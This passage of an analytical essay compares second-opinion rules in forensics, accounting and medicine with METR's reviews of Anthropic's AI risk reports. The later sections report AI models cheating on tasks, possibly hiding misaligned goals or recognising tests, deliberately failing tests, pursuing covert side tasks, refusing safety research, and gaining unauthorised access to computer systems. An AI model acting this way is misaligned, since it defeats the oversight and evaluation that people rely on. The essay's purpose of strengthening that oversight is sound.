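The arbiter sees only the cases on which the first two readers differ. If the second reader is swayed by the first result, the two will agree on some mistakes, which then never reach the arbiter. The skin study gives a rough idea of how often this happens. When the final diagnosis was wrong, at least one of the three readers had dissented in 81% of the blind groups, compared with 70% of the groups that saw earlier diagnoses. Blind reading also creates more work, because blind readers disagree more often even when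 the result is right. An organisation with nobody to settle disagreements gains much less from keeping its readers blind.

### Linear sequential unmasking

Dror and other forensic researchers later developed a procedure called linear sequential unmasking, which lets an examiner see everything eventually but controls the order. In a fingerprint case it works like this:

1. A colleague who knows the case holds back the suspect's print, the background and any earlier opinion.
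2. The examiner studies the crime-scene print alone, marks the details visible in it and notes how certain each one is.
3. The examiner files that record and only then sees the suspect's print. Further information follows in stages, if the examiner needs it at all.
4. The examiner may revise the earlier marks but has to log each change and the reason for it, and the original record stays on file.

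The procedure is "linear" because the examiner should reason from the unclear print to the clear one, and any step back is recorded. Green's error left such a record by accident, because the database search made him enter some details before he saw Mayfield's print. The Inspector General used that record to tell which details Green added or changed afterwards. With a proper log, Massey could have seen those late changes in March 2004 and been suspicious of them, though nothing would have forced him to reject them.

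Many second readers already work in roughly this order. Most of the specialists in the skin study said that when they consult, they look at the slides first, then read the earlier opinion before settling on a diagnosis. But they may not write down their first impression, and without a record nobody can tell whether the earlier opinion changed it. Kerr and colleagues suggest a blind reading followed by a discussion if the doctors disagree. They did not test that combination, so its advantage over either method alone is still a reasonable guess.

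The FBI chose a different remedy. The Inspector General reported in 2006 that the laboratory had announced blind verification with decoys, meaning that verifiers would sometimes receive prints that do not match. A verifier who receives only prints that the first examiner judged to match knows that examiner's conclusion without being told. For the same reason, Ulery and colleagues recommend giving verifiers a mix of all types of conclusion.

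### The case for showing the first assessment

A blind assessor can miss things that the first assessor already knows. In the skin study, help from the earlier doctor's observations seems to have made up for whatever harm anchoring did. Access to information also seems to have mattered in the two reviews of the Mayfield error. The panel had two days, could not take documents away and produced fairly general conclusions. The Inspector General had far more time, witnesses and material, including detailed charts of the correct match, and attributed the difference between the two sets of conclusions mainly to these advantages. It had also read the panel's findings but still disagreed with them.

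Sharing the first assessment is especially useful for finding faults in the tests. The government teams whose mathematics scores differed in 2024 found the cause only by comparing notes. An evaluator who hasn't seen the first assessment may spend weeks rediscovering a bug that the developer could have described in a sentence, or miss it and report a wrong score.

Most of this information is still useful after the second assessor has recorded a first judgement. The exception is information that would change which tests to run. The second assessor needs that before testing starts, because an AI evaluator may be unable to repeat several weeks of testing, whereas a fingerprint examiner can look again in minutes. Blinding also takes up experts' time. Checking every "different person" verdict blind would catch most of the missed matches, but Ulery and colleagues leave it to policymakers to decide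 whether that is worth the effort.

### How far the analogy with AI goes

Anchoring could do more damage in AI evaluation than in a forensic laboratory, because an AI evaluator's beliefs partly determine what evidence the evaluation produces. A fingerprint examiner gets a fixed pair of images and chooses from a few possible answers. Someone evaluating a frontier model decides which dangers to look for, which tests to run and when to stop, and knowing the developer's conclusion could affect each of those decisions. An evaluator who expects a model to be incapable of something may give up after a few failed attempts, and the weak elicitation will then appear to confirm the developer's view.

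A risk report may bias a second assessor less than the bare diagnosis shown to the skin specialists, because it contains reasons that a critical reader can check. In May 2026, METR rejected part of Anthropic's argument after reading it in full. That is only one case, and it doesn't show whether METR would have raised other objections if it had looked at the evidence first.

Measuring the effect in safety evaluations would be difficult because nobody knows the correct answers. Ulery and colleagues knew which prints came from the same finger. Kerr and colleagues relied on a consensus of specialists and admitted that the truth about some lesions was uncertain. Most claims about the safety of a frontier model lack even that kind of consensus. Researchers could avoid this problem in a trial by planting a flaw in a model and giving only half of the evaluators a reassuring first assessment.

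Fully blinding the evaluator is also harder. The evaluator usually knows the developer's overall verdict, since a company about to release a model evidently thinks it safe enough. Decoys would add a lot of work, because each would take the evaluator as long to assess as a real model. The developer can, however, temporarily withhold details such as its scores, its explanations for odd results and its list of the dangers it considered unimportant.

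## What do other professions require of a second opinion?

The bias experiments give a reason to keep the first assessment from the second assessor, at least for a while. Accountants and doctors have had written rules on second opinions for decades, and most of those rules instead call for the second adviser to find out what the first one knew, since an expert who lacks an important fact can be confidently wrong. The rules show what each profession worries about, but they aren't experimental results and seldom show whether the remedies work.

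### Opinions based on different facts

The International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants (IESBA) writes an ethics code that many professional bodies adopt. The Association of Chartered Certified Accountants (ACCA) reprints the 2025 edition in *The Chartered Certified Accountants' Code of Ethics and Conduct* (2026). Section 321 of the code applies when a company asks an accountant who does not already work for it how accounting, auditing or tax rules apply to its circumstances.

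IESBA is concerned that the second accountant may not have the same facts as the first, or may have too little evidence. Suppose a company sells machines under what looks like an ordinary contract, but has privately promised the buyer a refund on request. Its own accountant knows about the promise and won't count the sale as income. A second accountant, who has seen only the contract, says the sale can be counted. Both applied the rules correctly to the facts they had, but the company now has a professional opinion to use against its own accountant.

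IESBA suggests three optional safeguards for the second accountant: asking the first accountant for information, with the client's permission; telling the client about the limits of the opinion; and sending the first accountant a copy of it. The only duty specific to second opinions is that, if the client won't let the two accountants talk, the second must decide whether giving the opinion is still acceptable.

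### Opinion shopping

Opinion shopping means seeking further opinions until one is favourable. A company whose auditor rejects its accounting can ask another firm, which may be tempted to agree in the hope of winning the audit.

When assessors' errors are independent, an honest second evaluation catches more dangerous systems, but a developer shopping for a "safe" verdict is also more likely to get one. In the earlier example with invented error rates, two independent assessors each missed 20% of dangerous systems, but both missed only 4%. If the developer consults them privately and publishes only the verdict it likes, it can obtain a "safe" verdict on 36% of dangerous systems (1 − 0.8²). With five assessors, the figure is 67%.

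*AS 6105*, a standard from the US audit regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), makes it harder for companies to shop for a favorable opinion. The second accountant should explain to the company's managers why it needs to consult their auditor, and ask them to let the auditor answer fully. The auditor may reveal that the managers dispute the auditor's advice, or that it has already reached a different conclusion. The second accountant should also consider why the company wants the opinion and how it will use it.

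Under AS 6105, accountants should not write reports on hypothetical transactions. Otherwise, a company could present a disputed deal as a hypothetical without giving its name, and the accountant would have no auditor to consult. In a report on a real transaction, the accountant ordinarily names the source of the facts, warns that different facts could change the conclusion, and limits the report to named readers. The standard also covers oral advice if the accountant concludes that the company will treat it as an important factor in its decision.

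South Africa's Independent Regulatory Board for Auditors (IRBA, 2019) tightened its version of Section 321 for work starting on or after 15 January 2020.

| | International code, Section 321 | South African version | US standard, AS 6105 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contact with the company's own accountant | Suggested | Suggested | The second accountant should make it |
| If the company refuses contact | The second accountant decides whether to go ahead | The second accountant declines, barring exceptional circumstances | No specific rule |
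| Copy of the opinion to the company's own accountant | Suggested | Compulsory, at the same time as the client's copy | Allowed |
| Oral opinions | Allowed | Forbidden | Allowed |

IRBA forbids oral opinions because people can misunderstand them. The simultaneous copy ensures that both accountants have the same information. With the company's permission, a South African auditor may also ask whether it has already sought opinions from other auditors. This is the most direct defence against opinion shopping in any of these rules, but a company that is shopping for an opinion can refuse permission.

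South African auditors are not allowed to give a second opinion on another auditor's opinion of a company's accounts. This rules out auditing's closest equivalent to a confirmatory review of a finished assessment. A company that doubts its audit would presumably have to pay for a new audit.

### When a company changes auditors

A company can also shop by replacing its auditor. The outgoing firm is the predecessor auditor and the incoming firm is the successor. Under another PCAOB standard, *AS 2610*, the successor should not finally accept the job until it has questioned the predecessor and weighed the answers. It should ask about:

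- disagreements with the managers, and any reason to doubt their integrity
- warnings that the predecessor gave the company's audit committee about fraud, illegal acts or weak controls
- unusual transactions and dealings with related parties
- why the predecessor thinks the company is changing auditors.

The predecessor owes the company confidentiality, so the company has to consent before the predecessor can answer the successor's questions. If the company refuses, the successor should ask why and take the refusal into account. A predecessor that withholds information, perhaps because of a lawsuit, should say clearly that its answer is limited. Under ACCA's edition of the international code, if the company refuses consent, the predecessor must tell the successor.

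Firms may bid for an audit before speaking to the previous auditor, who need not answer questions until the company has chosen a firm. A company could use the bidding to learn which firm is the most accommodating. AS 6105 partly addresses this problem because it applies to firms that advise on a specific transaction while trying to win a client.

The successor should also ask for access to the predecessor's working papers, the record of what the auditor did and found. The predecessor decides which papers to show. According to the PCAOB, predecessors may grant wider access if the successor agrees not to comment on whether the earlier audit met professional standards, not to testify about its quality, and not to use its results as evidence beyond what the standards allow. A firm starting a new audit loses little by agreeing, but a reviewer hired to check the earlier audit couldn't agree, because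 its job is to comment on that audit.

Sometimes a successor auditor audits accounts that its predecessor has already audited, which the PCAOB calls a reaudit. The predecessor's working papers may help the successor plan, but they are not enough to support an opinion, and the successor takes sole responsibility for its conclusions. If it can't get enough evidence, it has to qualify its opinion or decline to give one. Some evidence can no longer be collected directly. For example, the successor can't count last year's stock, but it can count some of the present stock and check the transactions since then.

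The rules are looser for opening balances, the figures a company carries forward from the previous year. AS 2610 and International Standard on Auditing (ISA) 510, which covers first audits, both allow a successor to use the predecessor's papers as part of the evidence for those balances. By the same logic, someone evaluating a new AI model could take some background facts from an assessment of the previous model, but someone reassessing the same model would need their own evidence.

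If the successor auditor believes the earlier accounts were wrong, it should ask the company to tell the predecessor and arrange for all three to discuss the problem. If the company refuses, or the discussion doesn't resolve the problem, the successor has to consider resigning.

An outgoing auditor also has duties when it hands over its working papers. In 2018, Gridsum, a Beijing software company, replaced its auditor, Marcum Asia, with Haoxin partway through an audit. Marcum Asia gave Haoxin its draft working papers without agreeing on how they could be used, and the PCAOB fined Marcum Asia $100,000 (CPA Practice Advisor, *PCAOB Fines Marcum Asia $100,000 for Not Communicating Properly*). Without such an agreement, the recipient may treat unfinished work as finished.

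### When the company has assessed itself

In all these cases an outside accountant gave the first opinion, whereas AI developers mostly assess themselves. Large companies also assess themselves, using internal auditors to check their accounts and procedures, and under ISA 610 the outside auditor may use that work. The outside auditor must first judge whether the internal auditors are competent and systematic, and whether their place in the company leaves them free to report bad news. It must also repeat some of their work, and do more of the audit itself where the risk is high or judgement is needed. The outside auditor remains solely responsible for the opinion.

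A US auditor has more freedom to rely on its client's own staff than on the firm that previously audited the accounts. The auditing standard AS 2610 excludes the predecessor's work from the rules on using the work of others. This may be because an auditor can question internal auditors and test their work throughout the audit, whereas the predecessor has finished its work and left.

US auditors have also had to choose between judging a company's self-assessment and judging the company directly. Under the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002, managers of listed companies must assess their internal controls, the procedures that prevent error and fraud in the accounts, such as requiring two people to approve a payment. Auditors at first gave two opinions, one on whether the managers' assessment was fair and one on whether the controls worked. If the managers admitted that their controls were bad, the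 auditor would approve the assessment but report that the controls didn't work, which could easily confuse a reader. In 2007 the PCAOB dropped the first opinion, and under the current standard, AS 2201, auditors judge the controls directly.

In AI, that would mean giving an opinion on the model's risk instead of on the developer's risk report. METR's 2025 review of Anthropic's sabotage report was mostly an opinion on the report. But auditors can judge controls directly because they have accepted criteria for effectiveness. AI evaluators have no such agreed criteria, so a direct verdict of "safe" depends heavily on the evaluator's own idea of safety.

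### Patients who ask for a second opinion

The American Medical Association's (AMA) *Consultation, Referral, and Second Opinions* (2022) says doctors should assure patients that they may seek a second opinion. A doctor may not drop a patient solely for consulting someone the doctor didn't recommend. Doctors should also refer patients only to suitably qualified colleagues, share health information within the limits of confidentiality, and explain their findings and reasons to the patient. The AMA's *Opinions on Patient-Physician Relationships* describes this as ethical guidance, not law.

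The guidance lacks the accountants' safeguards against opinion shopping. The second doctor doesn't have to contact the first, ask whether the patient has consulted anyone else, or send the first doctor a copy of the opinion. A patient can keep visiting surgeons until one agrees to operate, though insurance may not cover every visit.

Doctors, like accountants, can have a financial interest in a second opinion. In *Second Opinions*, the Washington State Medical Association allows a doctor who gives a second opinion to take over the patient's care, but accepts that some will decline in order to avoid a perceived conflict of interest.

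Referring doctors also have leverage over specialists. In 1996 the AMA's ethics council considered reports that some primary care doctors would refer patients only to specialists who gave them discounts. The council ruled that restricting patients' choices this way was unethical. A developer that regularly hires outside evaluators could gain similar leverage over them.

### A second opinion that the law requires

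In England and Wales, some psychiatric patients get a second opinion whether or not they ask for one. Under section 58 of the *Mental Health Act 1983*, a hospital that wants to continue medicating a detained patient for a mental disorder more than three months after the first dose needs either the patient's consent or a second doctor's certificate that the treatment is appropriate, except in urgent cases. The regulator appoints this "second opinion appointed doctor", who can't be the clinician in charge of the patient's care or of the treatment. In England the regulator is the Care Quality Commission, which recruits consultant psychiatrists with at least five years' experience, according to its *Request a SOAD (second opinion appointed doctor)*.

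The second doctor sees the first clinician's case in full. Under *When a second opinion appointed doctor attends policy*, staff at RDaSH, a National Health Service trust, prepare the proposed treatment plan, the patient's detention papers and all the clinical records. The second doctor interviews the patient and considers other treatments as well as the proposed one.

The second doctor must also consult two people who have worked on the patient's treatment: a nurse, and someone who is neither a nurse nor a doctor. The clinician whose decision is under review can't be one of them. At RDaSH, the two talk to the second doctor in private and can comment on how the clinician reached the decision. The second doctor therefore hears from people who know the case but aren't defending their own judgement.

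A second doctor who disagrees with the clinician should discuss the disagreement with them in person and record the reasons. The clinician can't appeal. If the patient's condition changes, the clinician may ask for another opinion, but the CQC's policy is to send the same doctor back, which makes opinion shopping very difficult.

Courts have insisted that a second doctor who sees everything must still decide independently. *Detained patients and the right to refuse treatment* reports that in 2001 the Court of Appeal considered the official guidance to second doctors wrong, because the law required them to form their own view of whether the treatment was desirable and proper. In 2006 the court said that the law required "a truly independent assessment" and not just approval of the first decision, according to Legal Action Group's *R (B) v Dr SS and others* (2006). Neither ruling gives doctors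 a method for doing this, such as noting a first impression before reading the clinician's plan. The skin-biopsy trial suggests that telling doctors to be independent may not achieve much, because they can be swayed without noticing.

There is some evidence that second doctors do more than approve treatment plans. The CQC received 15,689 requests in 2023/24, and the review left the plan unchanged for 77% of patients, according to the law firm Mills & Reeve. Plans therefore changed for up to 23%, far more disagreement than the head of the FBI's fingerprint unit remembered. The figure doesn't show whether the changes were large or whether patients were better off. Clinicians may also propose more cautious treatment when they know someone will check it.

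Patients have a right to the second doctor's reasons but not to all the material those reasons were based on. In *Wooder, Regina (on the Application of) v Feggetter and Dr Grah* (2002, BAILII), a patient asked for written reasons and to see the report his clinician had sent to the second doctor. According to the judgment's summary, the Court of Appeal accepted a duty to give reasons but did not extend it to the clinician's request.

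The *Mental Health Act 2025* has since widened the second doctor's task. The doctor will also have to certify that the clinician made the decision properly, by weighing alternatives, helping the patient take part and considering the patient's wishes. This adds a confirmatory review to the fresh judgement, whereas US auditors moved in the opposite direction in 2007. The difference makes sense because a patient has an interest in both a fair hearing and the right treatment, while an investor mainly wants to know whether the controls work. People who depend on an AI developer's judgement have some interest in both how the developer decides and whether the decision is right, because the developer will make many later decisions that no outsider checks.

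The Act also lets the clinician personally certify life-saving electroconvulsive therapy if exceptional circumstances delay the appointment of a second doctor. That power ends once the regulator has appointed one. The hospital must report each treatment given this way, and the regulator must publish how often it happens. An AI developer that released a model before a planned second evaluation could accept similar terms.

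In July 2026 there was still no timetable for bringing these changes into force, according to Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Mental Health Act resources*. One obstacle is the supply of second doctors. CQC's *Monitoring the Mental Health Act in 2023/24* reports that the regulator was already struggling to find enough of them and expected the reforms to require more opinions, and to require some of them sooner.

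### What carries over when the client is the developer

The accountants' rules and the AMA's guidance conflict over how far to trust the person who asks for a second opinion. A patient who keeps asking until a doctor agrees will bear most of the consequences, so the AMA can leave the choice to the patient. A company that does the same passes the risk to investors and lenders, who rely on its accounts but never asked for the opinion. An AI developer is like the company because most of the people a dangerous model could harm have no say in who evaluates it. The accountants' suspicion is therefore a better starting point for second safety evaluations than the AMA's trust.

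The English second opinion is even closer to the situation in AI. The clinician whose decision is under review must request it, much as a developer invites an evaluator. But the opinion protects the patient, and the clinician has no say in who gives it.

The accountants' safeguards need some changes to fit AI. They depend on the client and the first accountant being different people, so that the first accountant can reveal what the client would rather hide. When a developer has assessed its own model, nobody outside the company can tell the second evaluator about a missing fact or a refused request. Sending the first assessor a copy of the opinion doesn't help either, since the developer will see it anyway.

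The nearest substitute is the English rule on consulting insiders. Under a similar rule, a second evaluator could speak privately to staff who worked on the model but did not make the safety decision. These staff would be less independent than an outside accountant because their careers, and perhaps their shares, would be at stake. A written question about disagreements within the company would also help, because a developer that lied in its answer might later be exposed.

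The question about other opinions applies unchanged to AI evaluations. Before starting, a second evaluator can ask the developer for a list of everyone else it has asked to assess the model, including those whose work it stopped early or never published. As in South Africa, the developer could refuse, but the evaluator could then report the refusal.

The rules for changing auditors apply almost unchanged if an outside group made the first assessment. If METR had evaluated a model and the developer then hired another group, the new group would ask METR about any disputes with the developer and whether the developer had limited METR's work. METR would probably need the developer's consent to answer, since outside evaluators often sign confidentiality agreements. If the developer refused, METR could at least tell the new group so, provided that its agreement allowed that.

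A regulator can also punish auditors for ignoring these rules, as it did Marcum Asia. AI evaluation has no established professional body with comparable powers, so an evaluator who wants the right to question staff alone, or to disclose that the developer refused a request, has to get it into the contract before the work begins.

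## What have outside reviews of developers' own assessments found?

AI evaluation has no binding professional rules on second opinions, but outside reviewers have published a few. Between October 2025 and May 2026, METR published three reviews of Anthropic's arguments about the risk of its own models. Each time, METR agreed that the risk was low but thought Anthropic's evidence was weaker than Anthropic did. In the third review, METR said it would probably have rejected the conclusion if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence.

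METR grades its objections to each claim by severity. A minor objection is very unlikely to change the main conclusion, a significant one casts real doubt on a claim but does not overturn the main conclusion, and a critical one would probably overturn it. METR has not yet raised a critical objection in a published review. Anthropic saw drafts and revised its reports in response, which reduced the number of objections each time.

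| METR's review | Objections before revision | Objections after revision |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | 6 significant, 17 minor | 3 significant, 9 minor |
| March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 | 8 significant, 15 minor | 6 significant, 9 minor |
| May 2026, automated research | 5 significant, 4 minor | 4 significant, 3 minor |

METR reports the totals in the first row. The other totals come from counting the objections in its updated reviews and adding those it lists as removed. The drop is only a rough measure of improvement, since some objections in the final October review were new, and METR withdrew others in March because of explanations Anthropic never published.

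### A wrong answer that came to light through a follow-up question

The first review began on 20 August 2025, when Anthropic gave a small METR team two versions of its draft report, one complete and one with the planned redactions. METR also received a critique by Anthropic's internal Alignment Stress-Testing team, samples from earlier alignment tests, and the evidence behind Anthropic's decision that Opus 4 had not reached a threshold for autonomous ability. Anthropic also let METR speak to Apollo Research, which had tested an early version of the model.

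Anthropic's general claims were that Opus 4 was unreliable at long, complex tasks, could not reliably hide its reasoning while attempting them, and was unlikely to have dangerous goals that persisted from one conversation to the next. Anthropic then considered nine ways sabotage could contribute to a later catastrophe, such as leaving back doors in code for a future model or poisoning that model's training data.

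Some of this depended on facts about training that no outside test could establish. METR therefore sent Anthropic an assurance checklist, a list of factual assumptions for the company to confirm or deny in writing, with a short explanation of each answer. It had used a similar list with OpenAI for GPT-5. The ten assumptions covered these points:

- Anthropic had not trained the model in a way that would quietly lower its scores on dangerous abilities.
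- The model had no surprising features or hidden abilities that METR didn't know about or couldn't reach.
- It did not do enough computation between one visible token and the next to think through something like deceiving a test without leaving a trace.
- Anthropic had not trained the model's written reasoning to look acceptable, or penalised it for mentioning deception.
- At no stage of training had anyone seen the model fail tests on purpose, and Anthropic had run monitoring that should have caught this.
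- METR's access was good enough to match the best performance seen inside the company, and included the model's raw reasoning.
- Anthropic knew of no other reason why the tests might mislead, and no other essential information that METR lacked.

METR couldn't publish the answers, but it asked Anthropic to let employees read them so that anyone who knew of errors could object. It also got permission to interview employees who had not seen the answers. Anthropic invited volunteers through its internal chat system and let METR contact them and other staff privately. By publication, METR had interviewed only one person, whose account did not substantially contradict the company's.

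METR asked for more detail on five subjects:

1. how Anthropic had checked that its monitors were accurate
2. a "deceptive AI" persona that had appeared in early versions of the model
3. how Anthropic had calculated the increase in effective compute from one model to the next (a measure that combines computing power with improvements in algorithms)
4. how much training pressure there had been on the model's written reasoning
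5. whether any employee had blown the whistle about the risk report or the documents it relied on.

The fourth question exposed an error. Models such as Opus 4 write out their reasoning before they answer, and a developer can read it to look for bad intentions. But if training penalises the model for writing about cheating, the model may learn to cheat without writing about it. Anthropic had said in the checklist that this kind of training pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found evidence that this might be wrong, and revised parts of the risk report. METR later attributed the mistake to miscommunication within Anthropic.

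This was the most important factual correction in the three reviews, and METR got it by asking, having run no test that could have revealed the error. The corrected answer also supported one of METR's three remaining significant objections, that Opus 4 might leave misaligned goals out of its written reasoning. The second was that the model might recognise tests without writing that it had, which would make Anthropic's alignment tests less informative. The third was that Anthropic had not explained how difficult it would be to sabotage its safety research or poison its training data. METR still thought the risk low, partly because the model's abilities were limited.

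### Agreeing with the conclusion but not the evidence

Anthropic sent METR its sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 on 11 February 2026 and a revised version on 3 March. METR published a review of each. In the updated review, *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR accepts that the risk was very low but not negligible, and makes two major objections.

METR thought Anthropic's alignment tests could easily have missed something. Many of them used artificial scenarios that Opus 4.6 might have recognised, and the model had misbehaved in ways the tests did not catch. While measuring its time horizon, METR found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated, compared with 5 for Opus 4.5, although it had not checked the two models in the same way. On another set of long programming tasks, Opus 4.6 cheated in more than 10% of runs. METR did not think this behaviour was as serious as having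 coherent harmful goals, but tests that missed these smaller problems could also have missed larger ones. METR said it was "uncertain" about Anthropic's claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be capable of hiding misaligned goals from the tests.

METR's other major objection was that Anthropic had little evidence on the upper limit of the model's abilities. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, and reported that none of them believed the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given better tools. Three had originally thought this likely, and two thought it already possible. Anthropic counted these five as negative only after contacting them about their answers, and METR worried that the employees might have felt pressure to change their minds.

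The same survey was the main evidence in the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. This section concerned the danger that AI would take over research in fields where rapid progress could threaten international security. Opus 4.6 already scored too highly on most of Anthropic's autonomy tests for them to rule the danger out. For METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic supplied the survey questions, and METR found serious faults in them:

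- The lowest probability that employees could choose was "<50%". Someone who thought there was a 40% chance that the model could replace a researcher had to give the same answer as someone who thought it impossible.
- The survey was named after the threshold in question, and the key table asked about abilities "that we don't expect to see", which may have encouraged people to understate what the model could do.
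- METR's own randomised trials with programmers had made it doubt that people can accurately judge AI's effect on their work.

The argument also had flaws that better questions would not have fixed. METR pointed out that AI could run all the experiments while people still chose the direction of research. This would fall short of full automation, but it could speed up progress dramatically and so create the same danger. Anthropic had also assumed, without giving reasons, that AI research would be automated before research in other dangerous fields.

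Anthropic had also miscounted the survey responses. One of the five employees it contacted did not directly answer the question a second time. Anthropic thought this person "was clearly answering something different" and reported that none of the 16 believed the model had reached the threshold. METR's March review had repeated the claim that all five changed their answers to no. METR discovered the mistake only when it re-examined the survey for a later review devoted to that part of the argument.

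METR (2026) published two versions of the May review as well, and recommends the original, which covers the report as it stood on 27 April. The original treats the miscounted answer as a significant objection, which the updated version drops because METR expected Anthropic to correct the count. The updated version also drops a minor objection, that Anthropic had left out the word "modest" when describing the better tools in the survey question. METR promised another review if Anthropic's actual changes differed in a way that mattered. Both versions reach the same overall judgement, because Anthropic could easily correct its wording but would still have only a weak survey to support its conclusion.

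METR agreed with that conclusion because of outside evidence. Its own tests suggested that the model was not capable enough, and months of public use had produced no credible reports of Opus 4.6 automating research in any dangerous field. In March, too, METR said it was more confident because the model had already been public for weeks without a major incident. A reviewer working before release would not have this evidence. METR wrote that without such evidence it would probably have asked for much more information and might have called some of its objections critical.

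### Objections settled in private

Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions for the March review, and some of the answers changed METR's assessment. For instance, Anthropic had used an AI model to scan its training environments, the simulated tasks on which it trains Claude, for anything that might reward seeking power. METR made a significant objection that the report gave too little information about the scan. Anthropic then privately described the results of the scan and of further checks. It also disclosed that the scan had failed on 4% of the environments, and that people had checked those and found nothing more worrying than in the rest. METR then reduced its objection to a minor one.

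Opus 4.6 scored much higher than earlier models on SHADE-Arena, which tests whether a model can carry out a suspicious side task without attracting attention. In another private answer, Anthropic told METR that its experiments had methodological problems and that the model's real performance was probably worse than reported. This made METR slightly less worried about the model, but slightly more inclined to think that other experiments in the report had undetected faults.

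METR withdrew two minor objections entirely after Anthropic gave private explanations. One concerned why Opus 4.6 refused to help with AI safety research less often than its predecessors. METR reported that Anthropic had explained the cause but did not disclose what it was. Readers have to trust METR's judgment of the explanation, and METR had to trust that Anthropic was telling the truth. METR did not assess whether Anthropic should have published what it shared privately.

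METR assessed the five formal redactions in the March report. Anthropic labelled four as protecting intellectual property, although one of these was only commercially sensitive, and the fifth as protecting public safety. METR thought all five were reasonable, but said Anthropic could have published some of the information in one passage with little downside. The redacted text did not greatly affect METR's conclusions, so the answers to METR's questions seem to have been more useful than the hidden passages.

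The redactions mattered more in the 2025 report. Anthropic argued partly that the new models were not dramatically different from earlier ones whose behaviour it already knew, but the figures and details behind that argument were confidential. METR considered these the only redactions that affected its assessment. At METR's suggestion, Anthropic told readers what kind of information it had shown to METR. METR could also confirm that Anthropic had marked every redaction in place, so readers knew which parts of the argument were incomplete.

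### A critique based on public documents

In September 2026, a group of critics without inside access to Anthropic examined its decision about the chemical and biological risk of Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic had concluded that the model could not replace the rare specialists whom a well-funded team would need to design and deploy a novel weapon. The critics agreed that this was probably right, but they thought the decision relied too heavily on the judgement of a few experts, possibly fewer than ten, of whom only three gave feedback on chemical weapons.

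The critics also suspected weak elicitation in an automated test of designing RNA sequences. The human participants could spend at most two to three hours on the task, while the model had two hours of tool use, a graphics processor and a million tokens. The critics estimated that the humans had received 2 to 10 times more resources, but this estimate is rough. At the prices they quoted, the tokens cost $50 and a specialist's time costs $150 to $250 an hour, so the humans' time would cost 6 to 15 times as much as the tokens, not counting the processor.

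A comparison of costs also can't show that the model would have done better with more tokens. In the government institutes' joint exercise, doubling one model's token allowance hardly changed its success rate. The critics suggested that Anthropic publish scores for several token budgets, which would show whether more tokens helped. They had to leave the question open, whereas METR could have asked Anthropic directly and adjusted its objection after seeing the answer, as it did with the scan of training environments.

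Public documents showed that Anthropic had given outside groups a near-final version of Mythos 5.1 to test for other risks, such as autonomous behaviour, but had disclosed no similar outside assessment of the chemical and biological risk. The critics wanted an independent assessor to see all the non-public data behind the decision and get answers to follow-up questions. They also noted that Anthropic had introduced no new automated tests for this threshold since late May, and that human evaluations may become too slow as models improve.

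Although the critics lacked access, their assessment was not blind, because they had read Anthropic's conclusion and its published reasons. They could therefore have been anchored just as METR could, and they had less information for correcting any bias. But they did not need Anthropic's permission to publish, whereas METR conducted its two 2026 reviews under an agreement that let Anthropic veto publication, though Anthropic did not use the veto.

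### How much METR could verify

METR had to accept much of what Anthropic told it. In October 2025 it received estimates of effective compute and an explanation of the method, but could not directly verify their accuracy. In May 2026 it saw no reason to think Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five employees to change their answers, but it had received only summaries of the follow-ups. It could check some capability claims more directly because it had measured the models' time horizons itself.

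When METR announced the first review, it warned that it had assumed good faith on many points and that its methods would not withstand a developer trying to game the process. The review depended on that good faith when Anthropic wrongly answered that the training pressure was negligible. METR asked for details, and Anthropic looked into the matter and reported evidence against its own answer. If Anthropic had simply repeated the answer, METR would have had little evidence to contradict it.

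To guard against false answers, METR let employees read the checklist and interviewed those who hadn't read it. Both safeguards make lying riskier, since a developer would have to deceive its own staff or rely on their silence. But there was only one interview, which is a very small test. An employee may also know nothing about the training decision in question, or may sincerely repeat the company's mistake.

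A developer can also mislead a reviewer unintentionally if it doesn't know what its models have done. In October 2025, METR recommended that Anthropic do more to record incidents and share them with reviewers, because finding no worrying incidents means little if nobody has searched hard. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests. According to Mowshowitz, models had unintended access to the internet 141,006 times in the evaluation concerned, and Anthropic noticed only when events at OpenAI prompted it to search its past records. METR had reviewed earlier models, but a checklist could not have revealed incidents that Anthropic had not discovered.

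In a letter published by the Office of Rep. Casar, members of the US House of Representatives asked whether and by what date Anthropic would publish the full findings of METR's planned review of the three incidents. They also asked whether Anthropic would hold back comparable training runs or releases until that review was complete.

It is also unclear how this kind of review would perform when the risk is high. METR thought the risk was low in all three of its cases, so it never had to tell Anthropic that a model was too dangerous. A developer facing that finding would have far more reason to withhold information or dispute it. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI policy institute GovAI, describes risk reports as a welcome gain in transparency but notes that they still rely largely on self-reporting. METR's reviews reduce that reliance by making the developer answer questions, but they don't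 remove it.

### When Anthropic requires an outside review

METR carried out these reviews as pilots. Anthropic has since set out a more formal arrangement in its safety framework. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July, the company aims to make comprehensive, public outside review its normal practice, but describes this as an experiment. It promises a full review only if two conditions are met together:

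1. The risk report covers a "highly capable" model. This means one that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or that has plausibly helped to double the pace of AI progress.
2. The public report is "significantly redacted", meaning that a reader could not meaningfully judge whether they agree with its conclusions.

Anthropic decides whether a model meets the first condition. If it underestimates the model, it won't trigger the review that might have exposed the mistake. METR criticized the staff survey that Anthropic had used to make almost the same judgement, that Opus 4.6 could not automate AI research. The second condition is easier to meet, because the report counts as significantly redacted if any of the chief executive, the officer responsible for the policy, the board, or the Long-Term Benefit Trust (a body set up to hold the company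 to its public mission) thinks so.

The Trust can also request an outside review of a risk report, whether or not the two conditions are met. Anthropic gave it this power in April 2026, along with the power to approve the reviewers that Anthropic selects. Reviewers must have relevant expertise, no financial interest in the company, and incentives to be candid, which rules out teams whose survival depends entirely on work from Anthropic and similar companies. A review that the Trust requests may be public or private.

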